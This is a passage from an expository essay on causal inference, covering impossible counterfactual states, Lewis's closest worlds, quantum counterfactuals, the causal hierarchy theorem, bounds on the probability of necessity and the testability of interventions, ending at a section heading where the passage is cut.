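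Suppose we want to double the pressure of our gas without changing its volume, temperature or amount. PV would then be 49.2 while nRT remained 24.6, so the state would break the gas law, and no process can prepare it. This is a different problem from the ambiguity about heating, because we have given a value for every quantity. The gas can reach 2 atmospheres only if something else changes:

| Procedure | Amount (moles) | Temperature (K) | Volume (litres) | Pressure (atmospheres) |
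|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 1 | 300 | 24.6 | 1 |
| Heat it in a rigid vessel | 1 | 600 | 24.6 | 2 |
| Compress it at constant temperature | 1 | 300 | 12.3 | 2 |
| Pump in more gas | 2 | 300 | 24.6 | 2 |
| Change only the pressure | 1 | 300 | 24.6 | Cannot be 2 |

"Had the pressure been 2 atmospheres" is therefore ambiguous if other things may change, and impossible if they may not.

A structural causal model doesn't rule out the impossible state. In the model of the rigid vessel, do(P = 2) replaces the gas law. The remaining equations still have a solution, so both the interventional and the counterfactual query have exact mathematical answers. A neural network that predicts the behaviour of gases will similarly return an output for any numbers we enter. No measurement could show whether the output for the impossible state is right, since no gas can be in that state.

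A modeller can avoid this by treating the gas law as a constraint that every intervention must satisfy, and by allowing interventions only on things an experimenter can operate, such as the heater, the piston and the valve. The pressure then follows from how the experimenter sets them.

She can also model how the gas reaches equilibrium. Suppose a flash of light heats the gas to 600 K before a heavy piston can move, and a heater then keeps it at that temperature. For a moment the pressure is 2 atmospheres, as it would be in a rigid vessel. The gas then pushes the piston up, and as the gas expands its pressure falls back to 1 atmosphere. Pressure and volume therefore affect each other. The usual causal diagram has no loops, so it can't show both effects with one variable for pressure and one for volume. It can if each variable has a separate copy for each moment, and a world model that predicts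 one short step at a time already has this structure.

Sometimes an experimenter can learn the effect of the impossible state without producing it. An engineer who wants to know what 2 atmospheres would do to the vessel wall could press on the wall with a ram, applying the extra force that gas at that pressure would exert. As in the experiments that Raghavan and Bareinboim describe, she changes the input to one effect of the pressure while the gas stays at 1 atmosphere.

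### Conservation laws

Conservation laws create the same difficulty. Suppose a sealed flask contains 5 moles of substance A and 5 moles of substance B, and each molecule of A can turn into one of B and back, so the total is always 10 moles. The amount of B in a counterfactual with 8 moles of A depends on how the modeller writes the law. If she writes it as B = 10 − A, do(A = 8) gives 2 moles of B. If she writes it as A = 10 − B, do(A = 8) deletes the law and leaves 5 moles of B, so the total becomes 13 moles, which violates conservation.

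In *Constructor Theory*, the physicist David Deutsch (2012) proposes to write all the fundamental laws of physics as statements about which transformations are possible and which are impossible. He calls a transformation possible if the laws of nature set no limit, short of perfection, on how accurately something could cause it repeatedly. On this account, a conservation law is the statement that no possible transformation changes the total of the conserved quantity across everything involved.

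Two transformations that are impossible separately may be possible together if they violate a conservation law by equal and opposite amounts. A chemist can't create 3 moles of A in the flask or destroy 3 moles of A in a bottle, but can pour 3 moles from the bottle into the flask. A flask with 8 moles of A and 5 of B is therefore reachable if the protocol includes the bottle. Describing the do-operator as setting a variable "from outside" the system obscures the need for such a supply.

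Deutsch's definition also separates states that nobody can prepare yet from states that nobody could ever prepare. Pearl notes that people can now manipulate rain by cloud seeding. Future doctors might learn to alter body fat directly, without the side effects of diet or surgery. But no future technology will double the pressure of our gas while its volume, temperature and amount stay the same.

Deutsch argues that a theory that rules out transformations is more fundamental than one that only predicts what will happen. An inventor who learns that her perpetual motion machine failed because one axle exerts too little torque might waste years on modifications, which she would avoid if she learned that the machine would violate a conservation law. Deutsch calls claims that a transformation is impossible counterfactual, but strictly they are interventional, because they are about what any intervention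 could achieve.

### Lewis and the small miracle

David Lewis's closest-world account of counterfactuals offers another way to avoid impossible states. To decide which world is closest, he ranked four considerations, which *Counterfactual quantum measurements* lists. In order of importance, they are:

1. Avoid big, widespread violations of the laws of nature.
2. Maximise the region of space and time in which the other world matches ours exactly.
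3. Avoid even small, local violations of the laws.
4. Give little or no weight to approximate similarity.

Suppose the laws are deterministic, an experimenter left her heater off at noon, and we ask what would have happened if she had switched it on. If no law is broken in the world where she does, its whole past must differ from ours, because the same past would have led her to leave the heater off. Alternatively, that world could match ours until just before noon, when a few of her nerve cells fire in a way the laws don't allow, which Lewis called a small miracle. She then switches on the heater, and everything afterwards obeys the laws. Lewis counts this second world as closer to ours because he gives more weight to an exact match with our past than to avoiding a small violation.

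By these rules, in the closest worlds where our gas has a pressure of 2 atmospheres, a small miracle leads somebody to heat the gas, compress it or pump in more. A world in which only the pressure differed would be less close, because the whole gas would violate the laws for as long as the state lasted.

Lewis's rules don't clearly make any of these worlds closer to the actual one than the others. He counts a counterfactual as true only if its "then" clause holds in all the closest worlds. If the three are equally close, it is true that something besides the pressure would have been different, but not that the gas would have been hotter. Critics object that Lewis gave no proper measure of closeness, and that it is often unclear what should stay the same.

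Specifying a protocol removes much of this uncertainty. The question "What would the pressure have been if she had clamped the lid at noon and heated the gas to 600 K?" describes a state she could have prepared. Lewis's and Pearl's methods both give 2 atmospheres.

### An atom that decayed

When an outcome depends on chance, a protocol does not settle what would have happened. Carbon-11 is a radioactive form of carbon with a half-life of about 20 minutes, so about half of any large number of its atoms decay in that time. Suppose one atom decayed 30 minutes after a laboratory made it. A protocol for putting the atom in the room next door would not determine whether it would have decayed at the same moment there.

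We can describe both rooms as precisely as we like, and we know that the half-life next door is the same. If each atom has a hidden timer that moving it doesn't affect, the atom would certainly have decayed at the same moment next door. If it has no timer, and its decay next door would have been a new chance event, the probability that it would have decayed within the same second is about 1 in 5,000. Both assumptions predict the same half-life in every experiment on atoms in either room.

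The atom resembles the two-coin example in this respect, but in that example we assumed that each patient had a definite background factor that nobody could measure. Standard quantum theory has no hidden variable that sets when an atom decays, so there may be nothing to measure. The interventional question still has an answer, because the theory predicts that half of the atoms a technician puts next door will decay within 20 minutes.

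### Unperformed experiments

In *Unperformed Experiments Have No Results* (1978), the physicist Asher Peres used a version of John Bell's theorem to show what is wrong with the simplest form of the view that the timer exists and quantum theory is incomplete.

Suppose a source sends one of a pair of particles to Alice and the other to Bob, who is far away. Each of them measures the particle's spin along a chosen direction and gets plus or minus. Alice measures either vertically or horizontally, while Bob measures along one of two diagonals. For a suitable pair of particles, quantum theory predicts the following:

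| Alice's direction | Bob's direction | Prediction, in 85 per cent of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical | Diagonal 1 | Opposite results |
| Horizontal | Diagonal 1 | Opposite results |
| Horizontal | Diagonal 2 | Opposite results |
| Vertical | Diagonal 2 | Same result |

In each run, Alice and Bob make one measurement each, leaving two of the four possible measurements unperformed. Suppose that these would also have had definite results, and that neither person's result depends on the direction the other chooses. We could then write down four results for every run, but no four results can fit all four rows. If the vertical and horizontal results are both the opposite of diagonal 1, they are equal. If the horizontal result is also the opposite of diagonal 2, then so is the vertical one, which contradicts the last row.

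Each list can therefore fit at most three of the four rows. If Alice and Bob choose their directions at random, independently of the lists, the predictions in the table can come true in at most 75 per cent of runs on average. Quantum theory predicts 85 per cent, and experiments agree with it. Peres concluded that no invented results for the unperformed measurements can fit all the correlations.

Counterfactual definiteness is the idea that unperformed measurements would have had definite results. *Counterfactual restrictions and Bell's theorem* (2019) notes that the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum theory rejects it. But a physicist could instead give up one of the argument's other assumptions. In Bohmian mechanics, a deterministic theory with hidden variables, every measurement in this experiment has a definite result, whether or not anybody performs it. The theory can reproduce the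 correlations because it allows Alice's result to depend on Bob's choice of direction, however far away he is.

Other critics question how much the theorem shows about counterfactuals. *Questioning the reasonableness of the quantum nonlocality debate* (2026) lists as a fallacy the claim that violations of Bell's inequality disprove counterfactual definiteness. *Quantum mechanics is compatible with counterfactual definiteness* (2023) argues that no contradiction arises if we compare the actual measurements with only one alternative at a time. In the example, we can always invent a result for Alice's other direction that fits what Bob actually found. Contradictions can arise when we compare several unperformed experiments.

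The theorem therefore does not prove that the question about the atom has no answer. But it does mean that anyone who wants hidden values for everything must give up some other assumption, such as that distant choices cannot affect results.

### Counterfactuals without truth values

In *A Semantics for Counterfactuals in Quantum Causal Models*, Suresh, Frembs and Cavalcanti (2023) extend Pearl's three steps of abduction, action and prediction to quantum systems. They warn against concluding from Peres's slogan, "unperformed experiments have no results", that all counterfactuals are meaningless, since the slogan would hardly be grounds for dismissing a medical malpractice suit.

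In Pearl's models, the background factors determine whether any counterfactual is true, and we use probabilities because we don't know those factors. In the quantum models, someone who knew all the background factors still could not always predict the outcome. Suresh and colleagues therefore distinguish the probability of a counterfactual, which is the probability that a statement is true, from a counterfactual probability, which is the chance an outcome would have had. On the latter reading, the atom would have had a 1 in 5,000 chance of decaying next door in that second, but the statement that it would have decayed then is neither true nor false.

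Some quantum counterfactuals have no probability. Suppose one source emits particles whose spin points up or down at random, and another emits particles whose spin points left or right at random. No measurement on the particles can distinguish the two sources. A physicist measures a particle's spin along the left–right direction, gets "right", and repeats the measurement. What would the second measurement have shown if the first had given "left"?

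With the up–down source, the first measurement could have given either result, and the second would have repeated it, so the answer is "left". With the left–right source, the result "right" means the particle already pointed right. "Left" was impossible, so Suresh and colleagues assign no number. The answer no longer depends on the source if we ask about a do-intervention instead. If the physicist had discarded the particle and replaced it with one pointing left, the second measurement would have shown "left" with either source.

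The ambiguity in the gas example also arises here. Suppose Alice and Bob each measure one of two particles that always give matching results, and both have just got 0. Whether Bob would have got 1 if Alice had depends on how her result came to be different. If her measurement had produced 1 by chance, Bob would certainly have got 1. If somebody had replaced her particle with one prepared to give 1, Bob would have got 1 with probability one half. Suresh and colleagues recommend the first reading when a question doesn't specify, because it requires no change to the experiment.

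### Probabilities for measurements nobody made

In *Counterfactual quantum measurements* (2025), Banerjee, Laverick and Wiseman propose a different method. They start from Lewis's account and consider only changes in what an experimenter chose to measure, which require no miracle because quantum theory leaves such choices open. They then hold fixed every recorded event that the choice doesn't influence, including events the person asking doesn't know about.

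For example, suppose Alice measures the vertical direction in the experiment above and gets plus. She knows that Bob measured diagonal 1, but not what he found. What would she have found if she had measured horizontally? Bob's result was minus with probability 0.85 and plus with probability 0.15. If it was minus, she would have got plus with probability 0.85, and if it was plus, with probability 0.15. The total is

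0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 ≈ 0.75

A physicist who ignored Alice's actual result would have answered one half. According to Banerjee and colleagues, the method of Suresh and colleagues also gives one half, because it carries over only background noise from the actual run, and here there is none. The two methods differ in which facts the alternative run must share with the actual one.

Experimenters can check each probability in the sum by repeating the measurements, but they can't check the decision to hold Bob's result fixed, because Alice can't measure both directions in the same run. Banerjee and colleagues call their answer a "supposability" so that nobody mistakes it for a probability that experimenters could observe directly.

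In 2026 they extended the method in a longer paper, *Counterfactual quantum measurements*, to cover experimenters who communicate with each other. For example, if Bob's result depends on a message about Alice's choice, it no longer stays fixed when we suppose she chose differently. They also calculate what one kind of light detector would have recorded from a glowing atom, given what another kind actually recorded. The answer can depend on the details of the actual record, so evidence from a past run can matter even where no hidden value determines the outcome.

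The 2026 paper also describes a case that Bohmian mechanics doesn't settle, in which the result of one measurement determines which measurement comes next. In this theory, the hidden variables fix the first result, so there is no principled way to say what the next measurement would have shown if the first result had been different. Determinism therefore doesn't guarantee an answer to every counterfactual question, because the question may suppose something that could not have happened under the same hidden conditions.

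### What a protocol can fix

The claim that counterfactual states are undefined rests on comparing a loosely worded counterfactual with a carefully specified experiment. The intervention "do(T = 600)" is as ambiguous as "had the temperature been 600", and specifying the apparatus and procedure makes both precise. Both kinds of question can also describe impossible states. For example, do(P = 2) can violate the gas law if the volume, temperature and amount of gas are held fixed. Specifying a procedure then only replaces the original question with one about a reachable state, such as the gas after compression.

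Both problems are therefore reasons to make the actions in a scientific world model correspond to physical procedures instead of bare values of variables, but neither is a reason to prefer interventional questions to counterfactual ones. Such a model could still answer questions about the past, as long as each alternative was something an experimenter could have done.

Irreducible chance is a problem only for counterfactual questions. Even if the technician specifies exactly how she would have moved the atom next door, there may be no fact about when it would have decayed. She can ask for its chance of decaying there, but that is the interventional question. If she also wants to use evidence from the actual run, she has to decide which facts to hold fixed, and the quantum methods differ on which ones.

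How much this matters for cells, fluids and climates depends on where their randomness comes from. Under classical physics, there would be a definite answer to whether a particular storm would have formed if the sea had been a degree cooler in a specified way. But the atmosphere amplifies tiny differences, so to find that answer a forecaster would need to know the original state of the air far more precisely than instruments can measure it.

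## Whether evidence can settle the answer

Experiments settle some counterfactual questions completely and narrow the range of answers to many others. An experiment tests a prediction about an intervention only if people can agree, without looking at the result, which actions count as that intervention. Both points qualify the second premise of the case for interventions, which is that experiments can check predictions about interventions but in general cannot check answers to counterfactual questions.

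### The causal hierarchy theorem

In the two-coin example, two models made the same predictions for every experiment but gave different answers about a patient. Bareinboim and colleagues proved that almost every structural causal model has a counterpart that matches it on every experiment but differs on some counterfactual question. They call this result the causal hierarchy theorem.

To state it, we fix the variables that we can observe and consider every structural causal model of them. Let M ~₁ M′ mean that models M and M′ give the same probabilities for all observations, M ~₂ M′ that they also agree about all interventions, and M ~₃ M′ that they also agree about all counterfactuals. If M\* is the true model, the counterfactual rung "collapses" to the interventional rung when

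M\* ~₂ M implies M\* ~₃ M, for every model M

The counterfactual rung collapses to the interventional rung when every model that matches the true model M\* on all interventions also matches it on all counterfactuals. A scientist who had done every possible experiment could then build any model that reproduced the results and read the correct counterfactuals from it. Similarly, the interventional rung collapses to observation when every model that matches M\* on observations also matches it on interventions (M\* ~₁ M implies M\* ~₂ M for every M). The causal hierarchy theorem shows that the models M\* for which any collapse occurs form a set of measure zero.

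In the theorem, "almost always" is defined by measure, which generalises length, area and volume. A line on a sheet of paper has zero area, so a dart that lands at random on the sheet will almost certainly miss it. Bareinboim and colleagues represent a model by the list of its counterfactual probabilities, which is a point in a space with many dimensions. The models with a collapse take up no volume in this space, so a model drawn from any smooth probability distribution over it has zero chance of being one of them.

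Observations alone never determine all the effects of interventions, because every model has a rival with the same observations but different effects. If some variables in the true model depend on others, the rival can have a single hidden factor that sets all the variables directly. We choose this factor's distribution to match the observations. Changing one variable then has no effect on the others. If the variables do not depend on each other, the rival adds a dependence that leaves the observations unchanged.

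The interventional and counterfactual rungs are harder to separate, because adding or removing a cause usually changes the result of some experiment. The proof instead swaps the outcomes of a few units. Ibeling and Icard (2021) give a small example in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, described here with 100 patients. In the true model, a pill does nothing, so 50 patients recover with or without it and 50 stay ill either way. To build the rival model, we take five patients from each group and swap the outcomes the two sets would have without the pill.

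| How patients respond | True model | Rival model |
|---|---|---|
| Recover with or without the pill | 50 | 45 |
| Recover only with the pill | 0 | 5 |
| Recover only without the pill | 0 | 5 |
| Stay ill either way | 50 | 45 |
| Total who recover if all take the pill | 50 | 50 |
| Total who recover if none take it | 50 | 50 |

No trial can distinguish the two models, but in the rival model the pill cures five people and harms five others. Swapping responses this way requires only two groups of units that respond differently to the same treatment, and almost every model has them.

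Experiments can settle counterfactuals about some systems, including deterministic ones. If a pill cures everyone who takes it and nobody recovers without it, we know what would have happened to each patient with or without the pill. Dawid also made an exception for such cases. They have zero volume in the space of models, but they can still occur, because real mechanisms need not be random draws from a smooth distribution over that space. Bareinboim and colleagues note that in parts of physics and molecular biology, scientists may know the mechanisms themselves and can then simulate any counterfactual.

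The theorem does not rule out causal inference in general. It implies that some higher-rung question remains open, but many others may have answers. It also applies only to what follows from data without further assumptions, and much of the field studies which assumptions would fill the gap.

More powerful learning does not let data from one rung settle questions on a higher rung. In *The Causal-Neural Connection*, Xia, Lee and colleagues (2021) study structural causal models in which neural networks compute the variables. They prove that such networks can represent the observations, interventions and counterfactuals of any structural causal model with finitely many possible values, but that the hierarchy theorem still holds for them. A network that matches all the data on one rung may be one of many that do, and most of the others give different answers on higher rungs.

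Ibeling and Icard prove that no assumption strong enough to settle counterfactuals in general is verifiable, even for someone who can sample from every conceivable experiment. They call a hypothesis verifiable if there is a series of tests that, as data accumulate, becomes certain to accept it when it is true, and that always has a limited chance of accepting it when it is false.

For example, suppose a million untreated patients all stay ill. This doesn't prove the assumption that nobody recovers without the pill, because the true recovery rate could still be one in a billion. But the data would fix the counterfactual answer almost exactly. If half of treated patients recover, the pill made the difference in more than 99.99 per cent of those recoveries. The theorems cover only exact answers, so they don't establish how wide the remaining uncertainty is.

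### The size of the gap

Emadi measures the uncertainty in bits, as the length of the shortest computer program that produces all the answers on a higher rung given the lower-rung answers as input.

In one construction, Emadi combines m separate copies of the two-coin example. In each copy, the pill either does nothing or reverses the patient's outcome. All 2ᵐ combinations give the same results in every experiment that sets variables to fixed values, so specifying the counterfactuals takes about m more bits. With 50 copies, there are about 10¹⁵ models that no such experiment can distinguish. In a larger construction, each of 50 outputs depends on its own subset of 50 inputs, and a private coin toss hides the dependence. Specifying the counterfactuals then takes about 2,500 more bits.

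A gap of the same size can exist between observation and intervention. Emadi describes a network in which a root variable controls 50 middle variables, each of which may or may not influence each of 50 outputs. The whole network is always either all 0 or all 1, so observing it reveals nothing about the 2,500 possible connections. If an experimenter sets one middle variable to 0, the outputs connected to it are always 0, while the others are still 1 half the time. Fifty such interventions, one for each middle variable, reveal all 2,500 connections if each is repeated often enough to estimate the probabilities. In the coin-toss network, no number of interventions would reveal any of the 2,500 bits.

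These are worst cases, in which the coins are fair and so no individual effect shows up in the averages. When a treatment changes the average, experiments also limit what the counterfactual answers can be.

### What a trial leaves open

Suppose 50 per cent of patients in a large randomised trial recover with a treatment and 20 per cent recover without it. One patient took the treatment and recovered. The probability of necessity is the probability that she would have stayed ill without it.

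Out of 100 patients, 50 would recover with the treatment and 20 would recover without it. The trial doesn't show how many people belong to both groups. The table gives three possibilities:

| Recover either way | Recover only with treatment | Recover only without treatment | Stay ill either way | Probability of necessity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | 0 | 50 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 40 | 10 | 40 | 0.8 |
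| 0 | 50 | 20 | 30 | 1.0 |

In the top row the treatment harms nobody, and 30 of the 50 treated recoveries depend on it. In the bottom row, it is responsible for every recovery among the treated, but it also keeps 20 people ill who would otherwise have recovered. For a randomised trial, the bounds of Tian and Pearl take the form

max(0, [P(y | x) − P(y | x′)] / P(y | x)) ≤ probability of necessity ≤ min(1, P(y′ | x′) / P(y | x))

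Here x means treatment, x′ no treatment, y recovery and y′ continued illness. The lower limit is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. The upper limit is 1, because 0.8 / 0.5 is greater than 1.

Enrolling more patients does not narrow the range from 0.6 to 1, because that range already assumes exact recovery rates. A trial with a million patients in each group would give us both rates almost exactly, while one with 100 in each might show only that the recovery rate with treatment is between 40 and 60 per cent. Tian and Pearl proved that the range is as narrow as possible, since every value in it is compatible with the trial.

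If we assume that the treatment harms nobody, which Tian and Pearl call monotonicity, the answer is exactly 0.6. A trial could refute this assumption by finding that fewer patients recover with the treatment than without it. But a favourable average can't confirm it, because all three rows have the same averages.

The trial still partly tests counterfactual claims. It refutes a model that gives a probability of necessity of 0.4. Its lower limit on that probability can even be enough for a court that asks whether an exposure probably caused an injury. *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (2025) points out that the probability of necessity is at least 50 per cent whenever an exposure at least doubles the rate of the outcome.

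Information about patients before treatment can narrow the range, as the severity of a headache did for aspirin, but in practice the improvement may be modest. *Bottleneck strata for bounds on probabilities of causation* (2026) describes a breast-cancer study of 192 patients in which researchers estimated the share for whom a treatment was both necessary and sufficient. The range was 0 to 23.7 per cent without information about the patients, and 0 to 16.8 per cent when the researchers divided them by observed characteristics. Because the lower limit was still zero, the study could not establish that the treatment made the difference for anyone.

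Observational records alone give much weaker limits. Suppose we only had records in which half of the patients happened to take the treatment, with the same recovery rates as in our trial. Out of 100 patients, 25 took it and recovered, and 40 did not take it and stayed ill. Only these 65 could be people who recover with the treatment but not without it, so the share of such people is between 0 and 65 per cent. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) gives this rule, which allows for hidden reasons why people took the treatment. The randomised trial narrows the range to between 30 and 50 per cent.

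### Counterfactuals that experiments settle

For some counterfactual questions, the upper and lower limits are the same. One example is how many of the people who took aspirin would have recovered without it. We know from a trial that 40 out of 100 people would recover if nobody took aspirin. In the records, 26 people took nothing and recovered. They are part of the 40, so the other 14 must be among the 50 people who took aspirin, which is 28 per cent of them. Earlier we used the severity of each headache to calculate this figure, but the trial and the records are enough.

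Shpitser and Pearl (2007) note in *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* that this subtraction works for any causal diagram, as long as the cause has only two values. With three doses of a drug, we would have one total and two unknown groups.

They show how a causal diagram can supply what is missing. In a simplified version of their example, a drug affects recovery only through its level in the blood. Some unrecorded factor, such as general health, may influence both the dose that patients choose and their recovery, but nothing unrecorded influences the blood level together with either of them. We want to know how patients who chose a low dose would have fared on a high one. The answer is

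P(Y_x = y | x′) = Σ_w P(w | do(x)) · P(y | do(w), x′)

where x is the high dose, x′ the low dose, w the blood level and y recovery. We can obtain the two factors from two experiments. In one, doctors give a random group the high dose and find that 80 per cent of them reach a high blood level. In the other, they let patients choose a dose but then control the blood level directly. Suppose that, among patients who chose the low dose, 70 per cent recover when doctors set a high level and 40 per cent when they set a low one. The answer is then 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 40 = 64 per cent.

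Shpitser and Pearl turn this into a general procedure. It copies the causal diagram once for each hypothetical world in the question, and all the copies share the same background factors. It then merges any variables that must have the same value in two worlds, and splits the result into parts that each describe a single experiment. The procedure fails if a part requires one variable to have two values at once, as happens with the probability of necessity. Shpitser and Pearl prove that in every such case, two models can have the same diagram and experimental results but give different answers, so no other method could succeed either. Their longer 2008 paper, *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy*, covers all three rungs.

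These counterfactuals are called testable because we can calculate them from experiments. But the calculation depends on the diagram being right, and there may be no way to sample the answer directly, as there is with a realizable distribution. Researchers can test parts of the diagram. If they hold the blood level constant and recovery still varies with the dose, the drug must act in another way too, and the 64 per cent is unreliable.

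### Separating the choice from the evidence

When no diagram settles a question, an analyst can report a range or choose an assumption. De Lara objects that in ordinary structural causal models the choice is hard to see. A common way to model a patient's response to a dose t is

Y = m(t) + U

where m(t) is the average outcome at that dose and U is everything particular to the patient. This looks like a harmless way to add variation to an average. But because U is the same at every dose, it commits the analyst to the assumption that patients keep their rank. Someone who is 2.8 points below average at one dose is 2.8 points below average at every dose. Multiplying m(t) by some number changes the predictions for the population, which a trial can test, and leaves the assumption about individuals exactly as it was.

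De Lara proposes models with two separate parts. The first gives the distribution of outcomes at each dose, which experiments can estimate. The second is a rule that connects a patient's position in the distribution at one dose to her position at another. The model represents each patient by a random curve that gives her outcome at every dose, and the analyst may choose any distribution of curves that matches the outcome distribution at each dose. More complicated causal diagrams impose further conditions on the curves.

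Suppose a larger version of the imaginary trial with Alice lowered the estimated average at dose 6 by 0.3 points. Each of the three predictions of her score at that dose would also fall by 0.3, but the rules behind them would not change, because no experiment gives a reason to revise them.

De Lara calls the rule arbitrary and unfalsifiable, but still lets analysts use one because definitions of harm, credit and fairness to individuals depend on it. His method requires them to state the rule they use. Following this approach, the developer of a scientific world model could train the part about populations on experiments and let users choose the rule for individuals, or try several rules and check whether a conclusion holds under all of them.

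### Single answers to open questions

Rovai (2026), in *WorldKernel*, tested what happens when a predictor gives a single number where the evidence allows a range. One test used two models in which 50 per cent of people recover without a treatment and 70 per cent with it. In one, the treatment harms nobody, so the probability of necessity is 0.29. In the other, a person's outcomes with and without treatment are independent, and the probability is 0.50. Rovai gave the language model Claude all the observational and interventional results, which are the same in both cases, and asked for the probability five times. It answered 0.40 every time. That is within the possible range of 0.29 to 0.71, but nothing in the data favours it over other values in that range.

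Rovai then generated 300 random structural causal models and asked the language model for the probability of necessity in each. In 28 per cent of them, its answer was impossible, meaning that no structural causal model that fits the data could produce it. In our trial with recovery rates of 50 and 20 per cent, for example, 0.5 would be an impossible answer. The language model's average error was 0.23. A simple statistical method that always assumes independent outcomes had an average error of 0.18 and never gave an impossible answer.

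The independence method did worse on 300 models of a treatment that acts partly through an intermediate variable. In 27 per cent of them, it was wrong about whether the treatment's natural direct effect was helpful or harmful. Rovai did not run the language model on this set, but gave it one case in which the evidence allowed any direct effect between −0.38 and +0.19. The language model answered −0.09 every time, which does not show that the effect could be beneficial.

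Rovai instead computes the range of all answers that fit the data, which necessarily contained the truth in every model. The number of impossible answers is surprising, because the limits of the range take only a few lines of arithmetic to compute. Rovai's conclusion that prediction cannot represent this kind of uncertainty is too strong, since the experiment scored single numbers and a predictor that gave ranges would avoid the problem. The experiment also tested a general language model on tables of probabilities, so it is evidence about scientific world models only by analogy.

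Rovai also narrowed the ranges by adding logical constraints, such as that one category is part of another or that two exclude each other. In one set of tests, this shrank the ranges by 32 per cent on average. The narrower ranges are only as trustworthy as the constraints. Experts can check many of these, but one permitted constraint, that treatment never removes anyone from a category, is a cross-world assumption like monotonicity.

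### Omar, Sofia and the meaning of an intervention

So far we have assumed that experiments can refute predictions about interventions. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) argue in *What is causal about causal models and representations?* that this is less straightforward than it looks. They begin with a dialogue between two characters.

Omar has measured two quantities, A and B. Both average 0, A has a variance of 1 and B a variance of 2, and they tend to rise together. There is no hidden common cause, so either A causes B or B causes A. Sofia is sure that A causes B, and she proposes a test. If Omar intervenes to set B to 5, A should keep its usual distribution, because changing an effect does not change its cause. Omar makes three attempts:

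| Attempt | What happens to A | What happens to B | Sofia's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Average 2, variance 4 | Average 0, variance 7 | B is not 5, so try again |
| 2 | Always 1 | Always 5 | You intervened on A as well |
| 3 | Average 0, variance 1 | Always 5 | As I predicted, A causes B |

Sofia's test could not have refuted her prediction. Suppose B causes A, and Omar sets B to 5 without intervening on anything else. A's distribution would then shift to a mean of 2.5 and a variance of 0.5. Sofia would reply that he had intervened on A as well, and ask him to try again. She would accept the result only if A had kept its usual distribution, which is what she predicted.

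Jørgensen and colleagues show that the problem is general. In a causal Bayesian network, the joint distribution is a product with one factor for each variable, its probability given its causes. For Sofia's model, this is P(A) · P(B | A). An intervention on B is naturally defined as an action that replaces the factor for B and leaves the others unchanged. If an action leaves P(A) unchanged and makes B always 5, multiplying the factors must give the distribution that Sofia predicted, whatever the true causal relation between A and B. They prove that, under this definition, every causal Bayesian network that fits the observations also makes correct predictions about interventions, and no action can produce data that refute it. They think the same considerations apply to structural causal models.

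This result, unlike the hierarchy theorem, does not depend on comparing two outcomes of one unit, and it also applies to the rung that Dawid and others regard as safe.

### Breaking the circle

Sofia's claim becomes falsifiable if we drop the condition about A and count any action that makes B always 5 as the intervention. But Omar's second attempt then refutes it even if A does cause B, because he set A to 1 by mistake. The condition is meant to exclude such mistakes, but it also excludes the results that would show she was wrong.

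Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this problem extends beyond one definition. They show that any rule for matching actions to interventions is circular if it has four properties that we would intuitively want. They then examine five rules that are not circular, though these may lack some of the properties. Under these rules, an experiment can refute a causal model, but the rules will sometimes classify actions in ways that seem wrong.

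Sofia could also settle the matter before seeing any data, by examining Omar's equipment and agreeing that turning a certain dial to 5 sets B and nothing else. If A then shifts to 2.5, she can't say that he did the wrong thing without withdrawing her agreement. But the experiment tests two claims together, that A causes B and that the dial affects only B, so a failure doesn't show which is false. To find out, she can look for other ways to set B. If a dial, a magnet and a chemical all shift A to 2.5, she could keep believing that A causes B only by assuming that three unrelated methods had the same side effect of the same size. It would be simpler to conclude that B causes A.

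A testable interventional query needs a protocol as well as a variable and a value. "Turn the dial to 5, then measure A after a minute" describes an action that anyone can perform, and a prediction about the result can turn out wrong whatever we believe about the action's side effects. A prediction about "Set B to 5" can be tested only after someone has decided which actions count as setting B. Rung-two predictions are therefore testable when they specify a procedure, but testing a causal diagram against the results also requires assumptions about what the procedure changes.

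Interventional questions need different assumptions from counterfactual ones. Omar can investigate whether the dial affects A by trying other equipment, so further experiments can provide evidence even if none is conclusive alone. In the two-coin example, the models would be just as hard to distinguish even if everyone agreed perfectly on what counts as giving the pill.

Circularity is easy to avoid in a scientific world model p(s′ | s, a) as long as a is a laboratory procedure and s′ includes something an instrument records. The risk is greater for a model that learns its own internal variables. Suppose a developer decides that one number inside a cell model represents stress, and claims that stress causes the cell to stop dividing. If the developer counts a drug as an intervention on stress only when the other internal variables respond as the model predicts, no drug experiment can refute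 the claim.

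## How well present models predict interventions

The third premise of the case for interventions is that predicting their effects is difficult and present models do not yet do it well enough. A model trained only on observations can fail because it has learned associations, which may not show what an action would do. Training on experiments fixes this problem, but the model can still fail on actions or systems that the experiments did not cover.

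### The error that more observations cannot remove

Suppose an online shop gives an AI agent access to separate services for payments, stock and shipping. The logs show that payment comes before shipment, but not whether payment triggers shipment or a manager's approval triggers both. If the agent forces a payment through, the parcel will leave in the first case but not in the second.

Song and Cai (2026) show in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* that a world model fitted to such logs has an irreducible error about interventions if a back-door path is unblocked. A back-door path is a connection between an action and an outcome that starts with an arrow into the action, usually because the two share a cause. In the headache example, the path runs through severity, and a model can block it by including severity in its state.

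For the headaches, we can calculate how large the error is. With z for severity, the gap between intervening and observing is

P(cleared | do(aspirin)) − P(cleared | aspirin) = Σ_z P(cleared | aspirin, z) · [P(z) − P(z | aspirin)]

which is 0.4 × (0.5 − 0.8) + 0.8 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.12. A model that has learned the observed 48 per cent perfectly is therefore 12 points below the true effect of giving everyone aspirin.

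More generally, let Q be a model's prediction of an outcome y after an action x. By the triangle inequality,

|Q − P(y | do(x))| ≥ |P(y | do(x)) − P(y | x)| − |Q − P(y | x)|

The first term on the right depends only on the world. The second is the model's error about observations, which shrinks as the model trains on more of them. As the model fits the logs better, the lower limit approaches the full gap. In the headache example, a badly trained model that predicted 55 per cent would be closer to the right answer of 60 than a perfectly trained one.

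Song and Cai find that data on responses to interventions help recover the links between services. A model with the correct causal structure can then beat the limit if it also has accurate models of the individual services. But an agent may not use the structure it receives. In their tests, causal information helped most with software tools whose specifications list what each action requires and changes. In dialogues and stories, agents often ignored a plain list of causal links unless a short cue made it relevant to the decision.

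### Populations of cells

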